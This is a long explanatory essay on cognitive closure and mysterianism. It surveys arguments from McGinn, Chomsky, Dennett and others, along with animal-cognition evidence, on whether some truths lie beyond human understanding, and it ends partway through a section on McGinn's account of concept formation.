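# Are some truths beyond human understanding? The argument from cognitive limits and why critics call it a cop-out

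## What the claim says and the kinds of unknowability

Cognitive closure is the idea that a kind of mind can be unable, because of the way it works, to reach certain truths about the world. Philosophers who take the idea seriously ask whether human minds are limited in this way and, if so, which truths they cannot reach. Those who answer yes for a particular problem, most often how a brain produces consciousness, are called mysterians. They hold that a natural solution exists but that humans cannot find it. Critics reply that the mysterians have given up too early, and often call the whole idea a cop-out. The idea of cognitive closure also comes up outside philosophy, often with a dog as the example.

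Holt (2012), in *Updike on the Universe*, recounts asking the novelist John Updike by telephone why there is something rather than nothing. Updike passed on an opinion he had come across, that the question is "beyond our intellectual limits as a species". He said that a dog looks at people with some sort of intelligence but must have no idea how they invented the internal-combustion engine. Perhaps, he suggested, people should imagine that they are dogs and that there are realms beyond their understanding. He said he was not sure he bought the view.

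The idea long predates Updike. In the late seventeenth century John Locke argued that our God-given faculties do not reach the deep truth about matter. He wrote of an "incurable ignorance", a phrase that the linguist Noam Chomsky quotes with approval in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014). In *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, a lecture of 1872, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond said that scientists facing an unsolved puzzle in the physical world can say *ignoramus*, "we do not know", and expect to know one day. But they have to say *ignorabimus*, "we will not know", about what matter and force are in themselves. He thought the origin of consciousness was just as far out of reach. The mathematician David Hilbert rejected the "foolish ignorabimus" in a 1930 speech and offered his own slogan: "We must know. We will know." The biologist J. B. S. Haldane took the pessimists'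 view. In the wording that the Boston broadcaster WGBH printed, he said that the universe is "not only queerer than we suppose, but queerer than we can suppose".

### Three claims in one answer

Updike makes three claims in a few sentences. The first is that some truths are beyond humans. The second is that the reason why anything exists is one of them. The third, introduced by the dog, is about higher minds. People understand the engine that baffles the dog, so perhaps something is to people as people are to dogs, and could answer questions that people cannot.

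The general claim does not establish any specific one, so each specific claim needs a separate argument. A driver who knows that some streets in a city are closed does not know whether the street ahead is closed. Mysterians recognize this. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn first argues that people might be unable to discover whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He then says that this is so far only a possibility and asks what positive reason there is to believe it. Centuries of failure, he writes, are "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", so he gives a separate argument about how people form their concepts of the brain and of experience.

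Opponents can therefore grant the general claim without giving much away. The philosopher Daniel Dennett did so, in a passage that Murphy (2025), in *Old and New Mysterians*, reproduces: he did not dispute the possibility in principle of phenomena that will forever defy human understanding. He disputed McGinn's use of it. Murphy, who writes a philosophy blog, puts the difficulty in terms of limits that nobody denies. People cannot hold a hundred numbers in memory or picture a space of seven dimensions. What connects those facts to the problem of consciousness? (The inference does work in the other direction. If one question has a true answer and humans cannot reach it, then some truth is beyond humans.)

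The specific claim also does not imply that higher minds could understand what humans cannot. Du Bois-Reymond imagined a mind, borrowed from Leibniz, that knows the position and motion of every atom and has technical powers to match. It could assemble the right atoms into a copy of Julius Caesar as he stood at the Rubicon, with Caesar's memories and ambitions. Du Bois-Reymond held that even this mind would have no idea how the atoms it had arranged could give rise to mental activity.

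McGinn is more cautious, and leaves open whether any possible mind could solve the problem. But he says that a large increase in general intelligence would not be enough. Even with much larger frontal lobes, our descendants would remain stumped as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. On his view, only a mind of a very different kind would have a chance. Chomsky likewise writes of a "differently structured intelligence" that might find human mysteries simple, and he notes that ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that humans cannot match without instruments. Neither relies on the idea of a "higher" intelligence, which suggests more of the same ability.

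### Four ways of not knowing

Much ignorance has nothing to do with the limits of human minds. Physicists do not yet know what most of the universe consists of, as Boudry (2019) points out in *Human intelligence*, but that does not mean they are unable to find out. Other questions may never be answered because nobody has the time, money or interest to pursue them.

Some facts are hidden from any observer in our location, however good their brain. Nobody on earth can observe events beyond the edge of the visible universe. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that an extraterrestrial with quite different senses and intellect would have the same problem.

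A third kind of ignorance is unavoidable for every mind. If some natural processes are indeterministic, meaning that nothing fixes their outcomes in advance, then nobody can predict those outcomes with certainty. Vlerick and Boudry add that even a godlike mind would fail, because the unpredictability comes from the process itself. The halting problem, which limits what any computer program can decide, is a similar case in mathematics.

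That leaves truths that humans cannot understand but other minds could, and the dispute is only about these. An uncontroversial example has to involve a less intelligent animal. McGinn uses the armadillo, which cannot solve elementary arithmetic problems that people solve easily. No one can give a complete example for humans, because anyone who wrote down the answer and understood it would show that humans can understand it. One can only state a question and argue that its answer is beyond humans, as McGinn does with consciousness.

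A rough test for ignorance caused by the limits of the human mind is to imagine a different mind in the same place, with the same instruments and data, and ask whether it could succeed where people never would. That mind could not learn about events beyond the visible universe either. It might well discover what the universe is made of, but as far as anyone knows, people might too.

The opinion Updike was passing on began with a different claim, that the question of existence is meaningless because getting from nothing to something takes time, and there was no time before there was something. A meaningless question has no answer for a higher mind to find, so somebody who thinks the question is meaningless should say so and leave out the comparison with a dog.

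### Cognitive closure, problems and mysteries

McGinn calls the disputed kind of ignorance cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. Because the definition concerns types of mind, one person's failure to learn calculus does not count. A property can be real even if a type of mind is closed to it. McGinn says the invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible parts, whether or not a given creature can form any conception of them.

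McGinn illustrates the definition with a mind of the kind the philosopher David Hume described, in which every idea copies an earlier perception. Such a mind could never perceive atoms, so it could never think about them, and theories that use atoms to explain everyday objects would be closed to it. It might still notice that the objects needed explaining. He expects it would always be mystified by the physical world, but would be wrong to conclude that the world was mysterious in itself. This matters for humans because it means a creature can state a question clearly and still be closed to the answer.

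Vlerick and Boudry explain that a diagnosis of closure is a strong claim. The obstacle has to lie in the mind, not in the world or the observer's location. It has to hold in principle, so that no amount of further work would remove it. It also has to be complete, so a field is not closed just because its progress becomes slower and more expensive each decade.

A problem is relatively closed if some minds could solve it and others could not, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. McGinn supposes that most closed problems are only relatively closed. He is unsure about consciousness, and says he would not be surprised if it were absolutely closed. If it were, the claim about higher minds would be false of consciousness, the question to which philosophers most often apply it.

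Chomsky covers much the same territory with the terms "problems" and "mysteries". Problems are questions that human minds are equipped to answer, even if nobody has answered them, and mysteries are questions they are not equipped to answer. He treats mysteries as relative to a species, so a mystery for rats might not be one for humans.

All of these definitions leave vague how much belongs to "the human mind". Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) illustrate this in *The end of science?* with X-rays. Human eyes cannot detect them, but people with X-ray film can, so whether humans are closed to X-rays depends on whether the film counts. Writing, mathematics, computers and colleagues extend thought roughly as the film extends sight. It is easy to believe, and not very interesting, that one person thinking unaided is closed to some truths. The claim worth arguing about is that people would still be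 closed to some truths if they worked together with all the equipment they could build.

### Representing and grasping

The word "understand" causes more trouble than any of these. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish two things people mean by it, which are representing something, or having a true theory of it, and grasping it, or having the sense that the theory is intelligible and that one sees how it could be true.

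Either can occur without the other. A student can understand every part of Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre, although it misrepresents the solar system. Boudry and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. They doubt that even mathematicians can picture one. We can still count its corners and edges correctly, although this doesn't help us picture it. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8; each new dimension doubles the number, so a tesseract has 16. Four edges meet at every corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

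The same difference, between grasping something and representing it, came up in a telephone conversation between Updike and Holt. Updike could not believe that the whole universe had once fitted into a point. "My reptile brain won't let me," he said, though he conceded that he could not disprove the equations. Holt answered that some things that are impossible to imagine are quite easy to describe mathematically.

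The sentence "humans will never understand this" may mean that nobody will ever have the true theory, or that people will have it but never find it intelligible. The second is a much milder limitation, and physicists arguably live with it already, since quantum mechanics yields extremely accurate predictions but is notoriously hard to make sense of. Boudry and colleagues complain that McGinn's definition, which uses both "grasp" of a property and "understanding" of a theory, switches between the two meanings, and that Chomsky does the same when he discusses mysteries.

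Whether Locke was right about matter also depends on the difference between representing something and grasping it. McGinn thinks Locke now seems to have been wrong, given what physics has since discovered. Chomsky sides with Locke. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself thought absurd. According to Chomsky, this remained just as inconceivable, but later scientists stopped requiring the world to be conceivable and settled for conceivable theories. This is close to representing the world without grasping it, so both men can be right about the history.

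### What "cop-out" alleges

Someone can call Updike's answer a cop-out and still think it is true. The complaint is that Holt asked for an answer and got an excuse for not having one. Excuses can be true. For example, a student who hands in no essay because the topic is hard may be right that it is hard.

The two charges therefore need different replies. Good evidence that human minds have limits bears on whether the claim is true, but not on whether a particular speaker is using it as an excuse, and catching a speaker making excuses proves nothing about the limits. The paper *The end of inquiry?* records two complaints close to "cop-out": that the pessimists' view is premature, and that it is a form of "epistemic defeatism". Both are about the decision to stop looking. A further complaint, that the claim is unfalsifiable, is about whether anyone could ever test it.

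The charge of evasion fits some people better than others. Updike wondered aloud how everything could once have been the size of a grape, then cheerfully said that he sort of moves on, which is what the critics object to. But du Bois-Reymond and McGinn each chose one question and argued at length that people cannot answer it, which gave their opponents premises to attack.

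## The analogy with animal minds

Several scientists and philosophers have made the argument behind Updike's dog more carefully. The writer Nicholas Carr, in *Mysterianism*, a short essay for the website Edge, calls it the simplest and best argument for the mysterian view. He writes that even the brightest dog will never master arithmetic, and the wisest owl knows nothing of the anatomy of the mouse it eats. Carr argues that if every other mind evolution has produced is limited, it is only logical to expect ours to be limited too. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that "just as animal brains have their limitations, we have ours." The astronomer Martin Rees uses the example of a chimpanzee, which cannot understand quantum theory, and suggests that some of reality may be just as far beyond people.

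In steps, the argument runs:

1. Every other species has intellectual limits, and its members do not notice them.
2. Human brains evolved by the same process as other brains.
3. Nothing about human brains exempts them from limits of this kind.
4. So humans probably have such limits too, and do not notice them.

Hardly anybody in this debate disputes that human brains evolved. Most of the disagreement is about whether something, usually language, exempts them from the kind of cognitive limits other animals have.

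This is an argument from analogy, so its conclusion does not follow with certainty. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares it with an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid thought other planets might well have life because they resemble the earth in being lit by the sun and, in some cases, having moons. This was reasonable, but nobody has yet found life there. An analogy can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously without proving it. Its strength depends on whether the similarity is relevant. As Demircioglu remarks, a book is not worth reading just because its cover is the same colour as a good book's. That humans and dogs both evolved is clearly a more relevant similarity, but they also differ in ways that could matter.

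### The rat and the prime numbers

In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, an excerpt from the two linguists' book of conversations, Chomsky says that a rat can learn to run quite complicated mazes but will never learn a prime-number maze, in which it has to turn right at every prime number. The rat lacks the concept of a prime, and there is no way to give it one.

This sounds like the summary of an experiment, but Chomsky cites none, and nobody seems to have published one. It would be hard to design. If the maze were a row of ten junctions, and the rat had to turn right at the second, third, fifth and seventh and left at the rest, the rat might memorize the ten turns. The experimenter would then have to add more junctions and see whether the rat turned right at the eleventh and thirteenth without further training. But a rat that failed might have lost count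 rather than lacked the concept of a prime.

Rats have some sense of number. *Evidence for a Mixed Timing and Counting Strategy in Mice* describes experiments in which Mechner required rats to press one lever at least 8 or 16 times before switching to a second lever for a reward, and the rats appeared to count the presses. Untrained rats are less exact. *Quantity Discrimination in Domestic Rats, Rattus norvegicus* (Cox and Montrose, 2016) found that they could pick the larger of 2 and 3, or of 4 and 6, but not of 3 and 4 or of 5 and 6, and that they did worse as the ratio between the two quantities came closer to one. An animal that estimates in this way would have great trouble telling the twelfth junction from the thirteenth. However, *Use of ordinal information by fish* mentions studies in which rats and chicks located an item by its place in a row and did no worse at later places, while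 bees could not do this beyond the fourth place.

Rats can also learn abstract patterns. Murphy, Mondragon and Murphy (2008) paired food with three-part sequences of a form such as ABA, where the first and last parts are the same, and the rats then applied the pattern to new sequences. Rats can follow some rules and keep some sort of count, but they presumably cannot form the idea of a prime number.

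A monkey ran into a limit of this sort in a real experiment. *1 < 2 and 2 < 3* describes how the psychologists Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace trained rhesus monkeys to touch sets of one to four items in order of size. The monkeys then put pairs of larger sets, of five to nine items, in the right order more often than chance. But the researchers could not train a monkey to touch the sets in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. This was one monkey and one sequence, and more training or a different method might have worked. Still, the result comes closer than the imaginary maze to showing the kind of limit Chomsky has in mind, because any person could learn that order in a minute.

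Failures like this are easy to misread, because an animal may fail one version of a task and pass another. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* stresses the importance of finding a setting that suits the animal, and gives the example of rats that had learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters gave them exactly three electric shocks at random times in each session. At first the shocks made the rats press less. With experience, the rats pressed faster after the third shock, apparently because they knew no more would come, even though the task didn't require them to count.

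None of this is a reason to think a rat could learn about primes, but it does suggest that the first premise rests more on common sense than on experiments, especially the claim that animals don't notice their limits. That claim is a reasonable inference, because an owl would need some idea of what anatomy is to notice that it knows none.

### What evolution has to do with it

Pinker offers an evolutionary reason to expect limits on human understanding. As Boudry reports in The Conversation, Pinker asks why natural selection would have given our ancestors the brainpower to understand the wider cosmos if they did not need it to spread their genes. Boudry answers that human brains did not evolve to discover their own origins either, and people discovered them anyway. The same is true of the earth's movement and the curvature of space. If Pinker's reasoning were enough to show that people cannot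 understand something, it would also rule out much that they already understand.

Boudry imagines extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago and study the upright apes they find there. The visitors report that the apes have no writing or mathematics and are wrong about the causes of disease and of the seasons. They also report that the apes can't conceive of curved space, because evolution has built flat geometry into their brains. They conclude that most of the cosmos is beyond the apes' understanding. But the apes' descendants, with much the same brains, discovered bacteria, black holes and the curvature of space.

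The story shows that the visitors would have put the limit in the wrong place, and anyone who infers human limits from human biology today could make the same mistake. It doesn't show that there is no limit. If the visitors had written a similar report on chimpanzees, it would have held up very well.

Chomsky gives a different reason, based on how organisms are built rather than on what our ancestors needed. An organism's structure gives it some abilities and rules out others. The build that lets people run 100 metres, for example, also prevents them from flying. He sees no reason why thought should be an exception. The properties of mind that make people capable of advanced quantum theory may also keep them from understanding something else.

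Chomsky's comparison with flight gives a good reason to expect some limit on what people can think with unaided brains. It gives a weaker reason to expect that limit to remain whatever they invent, since people without wings now fly in aeroplanes. Chomsky could presumably answer that somebody first had to think of the aeroplane. A tool can make up for missing wings, but it is less clear what could make up for a missing concept, or how anyone would know to build it.

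Carr and Chomsky suggest that denying limits to human understanding means treating people as something other than animals. Chomsky asks whether we are "some kind of angels", and Carr writes that a belief in unlimited human understanding seems miraculous, if not mystical. Boudry (2017), in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, notes that mysterians accuse their opponents of hubris. But opponents can accept that people are animals, because some animals have natural abilities that others lack, such as flight in birds. The question is whether people have a natural ability that makes other animals' limits a poor guide to their own.

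### Whether bigger brains understand more

In popular versions of the argument, minds rank from worms to chimpanzees to humans according to brain size. On this view, a being whose brain was larger than ours by as much as ours is larger than a cat's would understand things we cannot.

Taken literally, this is wrong about elephants. In *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014), Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human figure of roughly 86 billion. Almost all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The cerebral cortex, which matters most for reasoning and planning, has about 5.6 billion neurons in the elephant and 16 billion in a human. But humans may not have the most cortical neurons of any species. Mortensen and colleagues (2014),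 using a different counting method, estimated some 37 billion in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale. It seems likely that how neurons are connected and what they are for matter along with their number, though it is also possible that pilot whales have deep thoughts that nobody has detected.

A computer scientist has nevertheless tried to work out what more neurons would add. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), starts from round figures of 100 billion neurons for a human and 100 million for a cat. Humans have compositional language, in which a speaker combines a limited stock of words into endlessly many sentences, and cats do not. He asks what would become possible with 100 trillion. (On these figures alone, elephants ought to talk.)

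Wolfram's answer depends on computational irreducibility. For many processes, the only general way to find out what will happen is to run through every step. But he holds that any such process also contains "pockets" of regularity where a shortcut exists. Brains survive by finding the pockets that matter to them, and a concept is more or less a label for one. The word "rock" lets a person treat many different sights as the same sort of thing and predict how it will behave.

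Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. Wolfram suggests that a bigger brain could hold many more concepts at once, perhaps millions, and so model the world more precisely. It might need a richer kind of language to communicate them. It might also have a larger working memory, which holds the few items a person keeps in mind while thinking. He puts the adult human figure at 5 to 7 items and observes that people lose track of a sentence when its phrases are nested too deeply, so a mind with a larger working memory could follow sentences that we can't.

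Wolfram is speculating here, mostly about minds that have more of what humans already have. That leaves open whether people would be unable to grasp the larger mind's concepts or merely slow to learn them. He notes that translation between minds becomes more faithful, up to a point, the more one says. A concept that the larger mind expresses in one word might take humans a chapter. He also thinks the modern theory of computation might allow people to discuss such minds sensibly, even though one might have expected the attempt to be like asking a cat to understand algebra.

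### Questions that animals cannot ask

Dennett objects to the whole comparison because animals don't understand the questions they can't answer. In a debate that Boudry moderated and describes in The Conversation, Dennett pointed out that a dog will never work out whether there is a largest prime number, but will never understand the question either. People can state, discuss and improve the questions that are supposed to be beyond them. McGinn's analogy would therefore need an animal that understood a question but could never understand the answer, and no one has found such an animal.

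Dennett backs this up with the Library of Babel, the library in a story by Jorge Luis Borges that contains every possible book. In a passage that Demircioglu quotes, he argues that one of those books must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of consciousness in fewer than five hundred pages of short English sentences. He suggests that if people can in principle understand every sentence, they could understand the book. But if the solution needs concepts that people can't form, even the best book of that length will leave the reader baffled. It is also unclear whether somebody who follows every sentence has understood the whole.

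The philosopher Uriah Kriegel made a similar objection in 2003, based on the logic of questions. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) sets out his reasoning. On Kriegel's view, understanding a question means knowing what would count as an answer. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" may not know the weight, but knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not. The set of possible answers determines which question is being asked. So a person who cannot conceive of any solution to a problem does not fully understand the problem.

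If people understand the problem of consciousness, they can also understand its possible solutions, so the mysterian is wrong to say that these are beyond them. If they don't understand the problem, the mysterian has no grounds for calling it insoluble. Kriegel concluded that we should admit that we have no idea about consciousness or why we don't understand it.

### Replies to Dennett and Kriegel

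Children ask questions whose answers they can't understand, and every parent knows it. Demircioglu's example, as Bevandić reports it, is a child who asks where something is. The child understands the question, although some possible answers would take a knowledge of relativity theory that no child has. A person who can count only to ten can likewise ask what John weighs. (Thomas Nagel has a related example, about people who all have the minds of nine-year-olds.)

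Kriegel could reply that the child understands "Where is it?" by knowing roughly what kind of answer to expect, namely a place. But then the mysterian should count as understanding his question too. McGinn knows roughly what kind of answer he is missing, a natural property of the brain that accounts for consciousness, and Demircioglu notes that McGinn compares it with the way a liver secretes bile. If a rough idea of the answer is enough to understand a question, people can understand a question and be closed to its answer. If they must be able to understand every possible answer, then the child doesn't understand "Where is it?", which is hard to believe.

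The example of a child who cannot understand relativity is weaker support for the mysterian than it first appears, because the child may grow up to learn it, while cognitive closure is supposed to be permanent. The example does show that it is possible to ask a question and be unable to understand the answer.

In his main reply to the objection about animals, Demircioglu distinguishes linguistic closure, in which an animal is closed to something because it can't understand questions about it, from non-linguistic closure, which has nothing to do with understanding questions. A colour-blind animal is closed to redness, but not because it fails to understand questions about redness. Similarly, a keen-nosed animal's access to smells doesn't depend on understanding questions about them. Since some animal limits do not come from a lack of language, having language need not free humans from limits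 of the same sort. Demircioglu also replied directly to Kriegel in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017). In *A Study on McGinn’s Mysterianism*, Işıkgil (2016) agrees that the objection from language does not defeat McGinn.

The logic of this reply works, but its examples are about the senses, and people have often found ways around the limits of their senses. A colour-blind physicist lacks the experience of seeing red but can still measure the wavelength of red light and have a true theory of it. The mysterian needs a limit that blocks the theory too. Demircioglu himself says it is unclear whether the closure McGinn has in mind is linguistic or non-linguistic, so the reply may save the analogy without giving much support to McGinn's claim about consciousness.

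Demircioglu grants his opponents that humans can ask about any property, because asking requires so little knowledge. Someone who asks "What is that property that physicists call space-time?" has asked about space-time while knowing next to nothing about it. This concession helps his case, because if asking is that easy, the ability to ask a question is poor evidence of the ability to understand the answer.

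In his Dewey lecture *What Can We Understand?*, Chomsky (2014) says that our innate make-up lets us formulate a rich variety of questions but prevents us from formulating others, which a different mind might recognize as the right ones to ask. If so, we are in the dog's position after all with respect to those questions. Dennett's objection does not address this possibility, since it concerns only questions we can state.

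Boudry grants that there may be questions nobody can frame, but he replies that nothing can be said about them, and that it is arrogant rather than modest to assume some will stay unknown forever. No one can describe such questions, but the analogy was meant as a reason to expect them, and one can have a reason to expect something without being able to describe it. A librarian who finds pages missing from every other copy of an encyclopedia can reasonably suspect that the last copy is missing pages too, without knowing what was on them.

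### Whether the human difference is one of degree or kind

The analogy is strongest if human minds differ from those of other apes only in degree, and weakest if people have some ability that other apes lack entirely. Researchers have argued for decades about whether such an ability exists, and language was the obvious candidate.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee, Washoe, from the American space programme and taught her to sign. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), observers took her signing as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Based on her work with the gorilla Koko, a later researcher, Patterson, declared that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man". Her collaborators regularly accused her of reading too much into Koko's signs and of picking the best anecdotes for the press.

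Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who later worked on the monkeys, expected to confirm that apes could learn language. Columbia Magazine describes him as a follower of B. F. Skinner, who thought that language is learned and could therefore be taught to other primates. Terrace had a chimpanzee raised among people and named him Nim Chimpsky. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), he and his colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations of signs. A child's sentences get longer as the child learns, but the average length of Nim's utterances stayed between about 1.1 and 1.6 signs. His longest, at sixteen signs, was mostly repeated requests for an orange. Videotapes showed that his teachers had prompted much of what he signed, and Terrace changed his mind. One chimpanzee can't settle what all chimpanzees could do, but the result is more telling because Terrace had hoped for the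 opposite.

Another chimpanzee, a young one called Ayumu, outscored university students on a memory task, but he had practised far more than they had. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, flashed five numerals on a screen, covered them with white squares and had the subject touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu got roughly 80% of trials right and the students about 40%. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) later found that trained people could match Ayumu, and Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students to surpass him, as Collins recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*. Read and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence and put chimpanzee working memory at about two items, similar to that of a child of four or five.

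Comparisons between species often go wrong in this way. One study found that Harvard undergraduates failed to spot patterns in three-word sequences that bees, rats and sleeping newborns can pick up. Language Log's *The texture of time* points out that the students would surely have passed the tests given to the other subjects, who would surely have failed the students' test. Still, animals may be better than people at some tasks. The British Psychological Society reports an experiment by Ben Vermaercke and colleagues in which 16 rats and 24 people learned to sort striped patterns into categories in two ways, and the rats did clearly better on one of them. That result fits Chomsky's view that minds have different strengths better than it fits a single ranking from lower to higher minds.

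*Darwin's Mistake* (2008), by Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, is the best-known case for a difference in kind. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another. But they argue that animals can't reason about relations between relations, which depends on the roles things play rather than how they look. A person can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although the two pairs look nothing alike. They reinterpret many apparent animal successes as simpler perception. For example, a pigeon can learn to tell a display of sixteen identical pictures from a display of sixteen different ones, but it may be detecting how varied the display is, and it does much worse when there are only a few pictures.

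Cantlon (2024) doubts that any single ability of this kind explains what makes humans distinctive. Humans are unusual in language, mathematics, logic, social reasoning and tool use, and researchers in each field tend to propose the ability they study as the crucial one. They can't all be right, and an ability that explains language may do little to explain tool use. If she is right, there may have been no single step that separated human minds from those of other animals.

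Even if human minds differ in kind from animal minds, they could still have limits. Bats navigate by echoes far better than unaided people can, but they still cannot perceive everything. To conclude that nothing is beyond humans because they can do something no other animal can, one would need an argument that this ability has no upper limit. Some people do argue this, but they draw on the theory of computation rather than on studies of apes. Penn and his colleagues weaken the analogy by giving a reason to treat humans separately, but it remains a reason to expect limits of some sort.

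### How far the analogy reaches

Dogs, owls and rats all lack writing, mathematics and science, so their failures may have a common cause that does not apply to people. Species therefore should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence, and a million limited species could be little more evidence than one. This is why no one can turn the analogy into a percentage. In the absence of better evidence, one might say that the analogy makes some human limit more likely than not, but this conclusion deserves far less confidence than Chomsky's word "truism" suggests.

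Even Kriegel, a leading critic of the analogy, accepts that we cannot assume an evolved mind could know everything, even in principle.

The analogy does not help identify which questions are beyond human understanding. The questions that mysterians name, such as how the brain produces consciousness, are the ones least like the animal cases, because people have asked them for centuries, while rats never wonder about prime numbers at all. To show that a particular question is beyond us, one has to study how humans form ideas rather than rely on comparisons with animals.

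## Arguments from the structure of the human mind

Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor give a reason to expect limits that rests on how people learn rather than on comparisons with other animals. A list of numbers that begins 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8, if each number doubles the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one each time. However long the list gets, infinitely many rules will fit it, just as infinitely many hypotheses will fit any other body of evidence. A mind that took them all equally seriously would never learn anything. To learn, a mind has to favour some hypotheses and ignore most of the rest before the evidence comes in.

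Chomsky first made this point about language. Children learn the grammar of their language even though the speech they hear is too incomplete to determine it, so he concluded that they are born with a "universal grammar" that limits which grammars they consider. This limit lets them learn, but it also means there could be languages that no human child could learn in the ordinary way.

In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) explains how Chomsky extends this to science. Chomsky supposes that people have a "science-forming faculty", which leads them to consider some kinds of theory and not others. Alien scientists with a different faculty might reach theories that we never could. If he is right, the aliens have limits too, because any mind that learns from limited evidence needs some built-in preferences.

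Fodor's version is more general. He argued in 1983 that any theory of psychology has to give the mind some structure of its own, since things without such structure, like bricks, have no beliefs and learn nothing. He found it hard to see how a mind could have a structure and still be able to form every belief. He also held that every basic concept is innate and that people make new concepts only by combining basic ones, so the concepts true science needs may not be among the combinations. Dennett (1991) ridicules this theory of concepts in his review *The Brain and its Boundaries*, saying it implies that Aristotle had the concepts of airplane and electron in his brain but never used them. Fodor's argument about structure does not depend on that theory.

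Vlerick accepts that the mind's structure limits the ways people can represent the world. He denies that this puts any part of the world out of reach, because two minds can represent the same thing differently. One creature might locate a point by two numbers, its horizontal and vertical distances. Another might divide space into squares, divide the square containing the point into smaller squares, and repeat this until it reached the point. Even if the second creature couldn't think in coordinates, it could still find every point that the first could.

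This shows that Fodor's conclusion does not follow from his premises, but not that it is false. A creature that could represent places but not times could never work out when something happened by subdividing squares. Fodor's argument leaves open whether human ways of thinking are like the squares, which cover everything in their own way, or like a mind without the idea of time. Neither Fodor nor Chomsky says which truths are out of reach, and Chomsky doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

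### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn does name a question, and he tries to identify the feature of human thought that blocks the answer. His 1989 argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
2. Introspection, the direct awareness people have of their own experiences, cannot reveal P.
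3. Perception cannot reveal P, because the senses show only spatial properties and no spatial property could explain consciousness.
4. The concepts people form to explain what they perceive are of the same general kind as what they perceive, so these concepts will not reach P either.
5. People have no other route to P, so they are closed to it.

McGinn defends the first premise by ruling out the alternatives. Changes in the brain go with changes in experience, and he thinks something must account for this. He rejects a miracle as the explanation, and he finds it implausible that the connection is a brute fact, with no explanation at all. He compares the case to the origin of life, where people rightly expect a natural account of how living things came from lifeless matter, whether or not anybody can find it. Some philosophers are willing to accept the connection as a brute fact, and so reject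 the premise.

### What introspection leaves out

Someone with a toothache knows what the pain is like but cannot tell by introspection how it depends on the brain. Hardly anyone disputes this. Pérez (2005), who rejects McGinn's conclusion, grants in *Mysteries and Scandals* that neither introspection nor perception would give us P, the property of the brain that McGinn says explains consciousness.

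McGinn adds a more ambitious argument about bats. He argues that people cannot form the concept of an experience they could never have, such as what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. A full theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experience, so anyone who understood the theory would know what that experience is like. No human can know that, so no human can understand the theory. But McGinn says that even if we could explain how our own brains produce experience, we could not do the same for bats and Martians. That leaves open a solution for humans, which most people would regard as a triumph.

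In *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem*, de Léon (1995) finds two gaps in the bat argument. First, McGinn sometimes uses P to mean whatever makes a brain conscious at all, and sometimes whatever gives it one particular experience. Someone who knew the general property would understand what makes bats conscious without knowing what it is like to be a bat. Second, knowing a property is different from having the theory that explains what it does. In *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, Arias Domínguez (2019) points out that a person can know that some materials conduct electricity without knowing Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. Similarly, physicists have measured more than twenty constants of particle physics that no theory yet explains.

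So researchers might come across P, or may already have, without recognizing it. But the missing theory could still be beyond us, as de Léon admits.

### What perception shows

A surgeon looking into a living brain can see its shape and colour but not what the patient is experiencing. McGinn invites readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would explain how it produces consciousness. He predicts that they will fail, because the senses present everything as laid out in space. We can understand why water is liquid because both the liquid and its molecules are spatial, and we can picture the liquid as made of molecules. But consciousness does not seem to be made of smaller spatial processes.

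De Léon cannot think of a suitable property either, but he does not take this as proof that there is none. Arias Domínguez gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who spent the second half of the nineteenth century unable to imagine any source of energy for the stars except gravity, and mocked the idea that there might be another. In 1920 Arthur Eddington suggested nuclear fusion. McGinn could reply that Kelvin at least knew he was looking for a source of energy, whereas nobody knows what sort of property would explain consciousness. This difference makes consciousness harder to explain than starlight, but it does not show that explaining it is impossible.

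McGinn thinks people can understand things they cannot perceive. The imaginary Humean mind, as he describes it, lacks this ability and could never think about atoms, whereas real people form hypotheses about things nobody has seen. His argument therefore needs the premise about concepts, which is its most vulnerable point.

### Where new concepts come from

McGinn says that a "principle of homogeneity" governs how people get from observations to theoretical concepts. They arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by thinking of ordinary objects and then of much smaller ones of the same general kind. Applying the same procedure to a brain leads only to the idea of smaller pieces of brain, which explain consciousness no better than the larger ones do.

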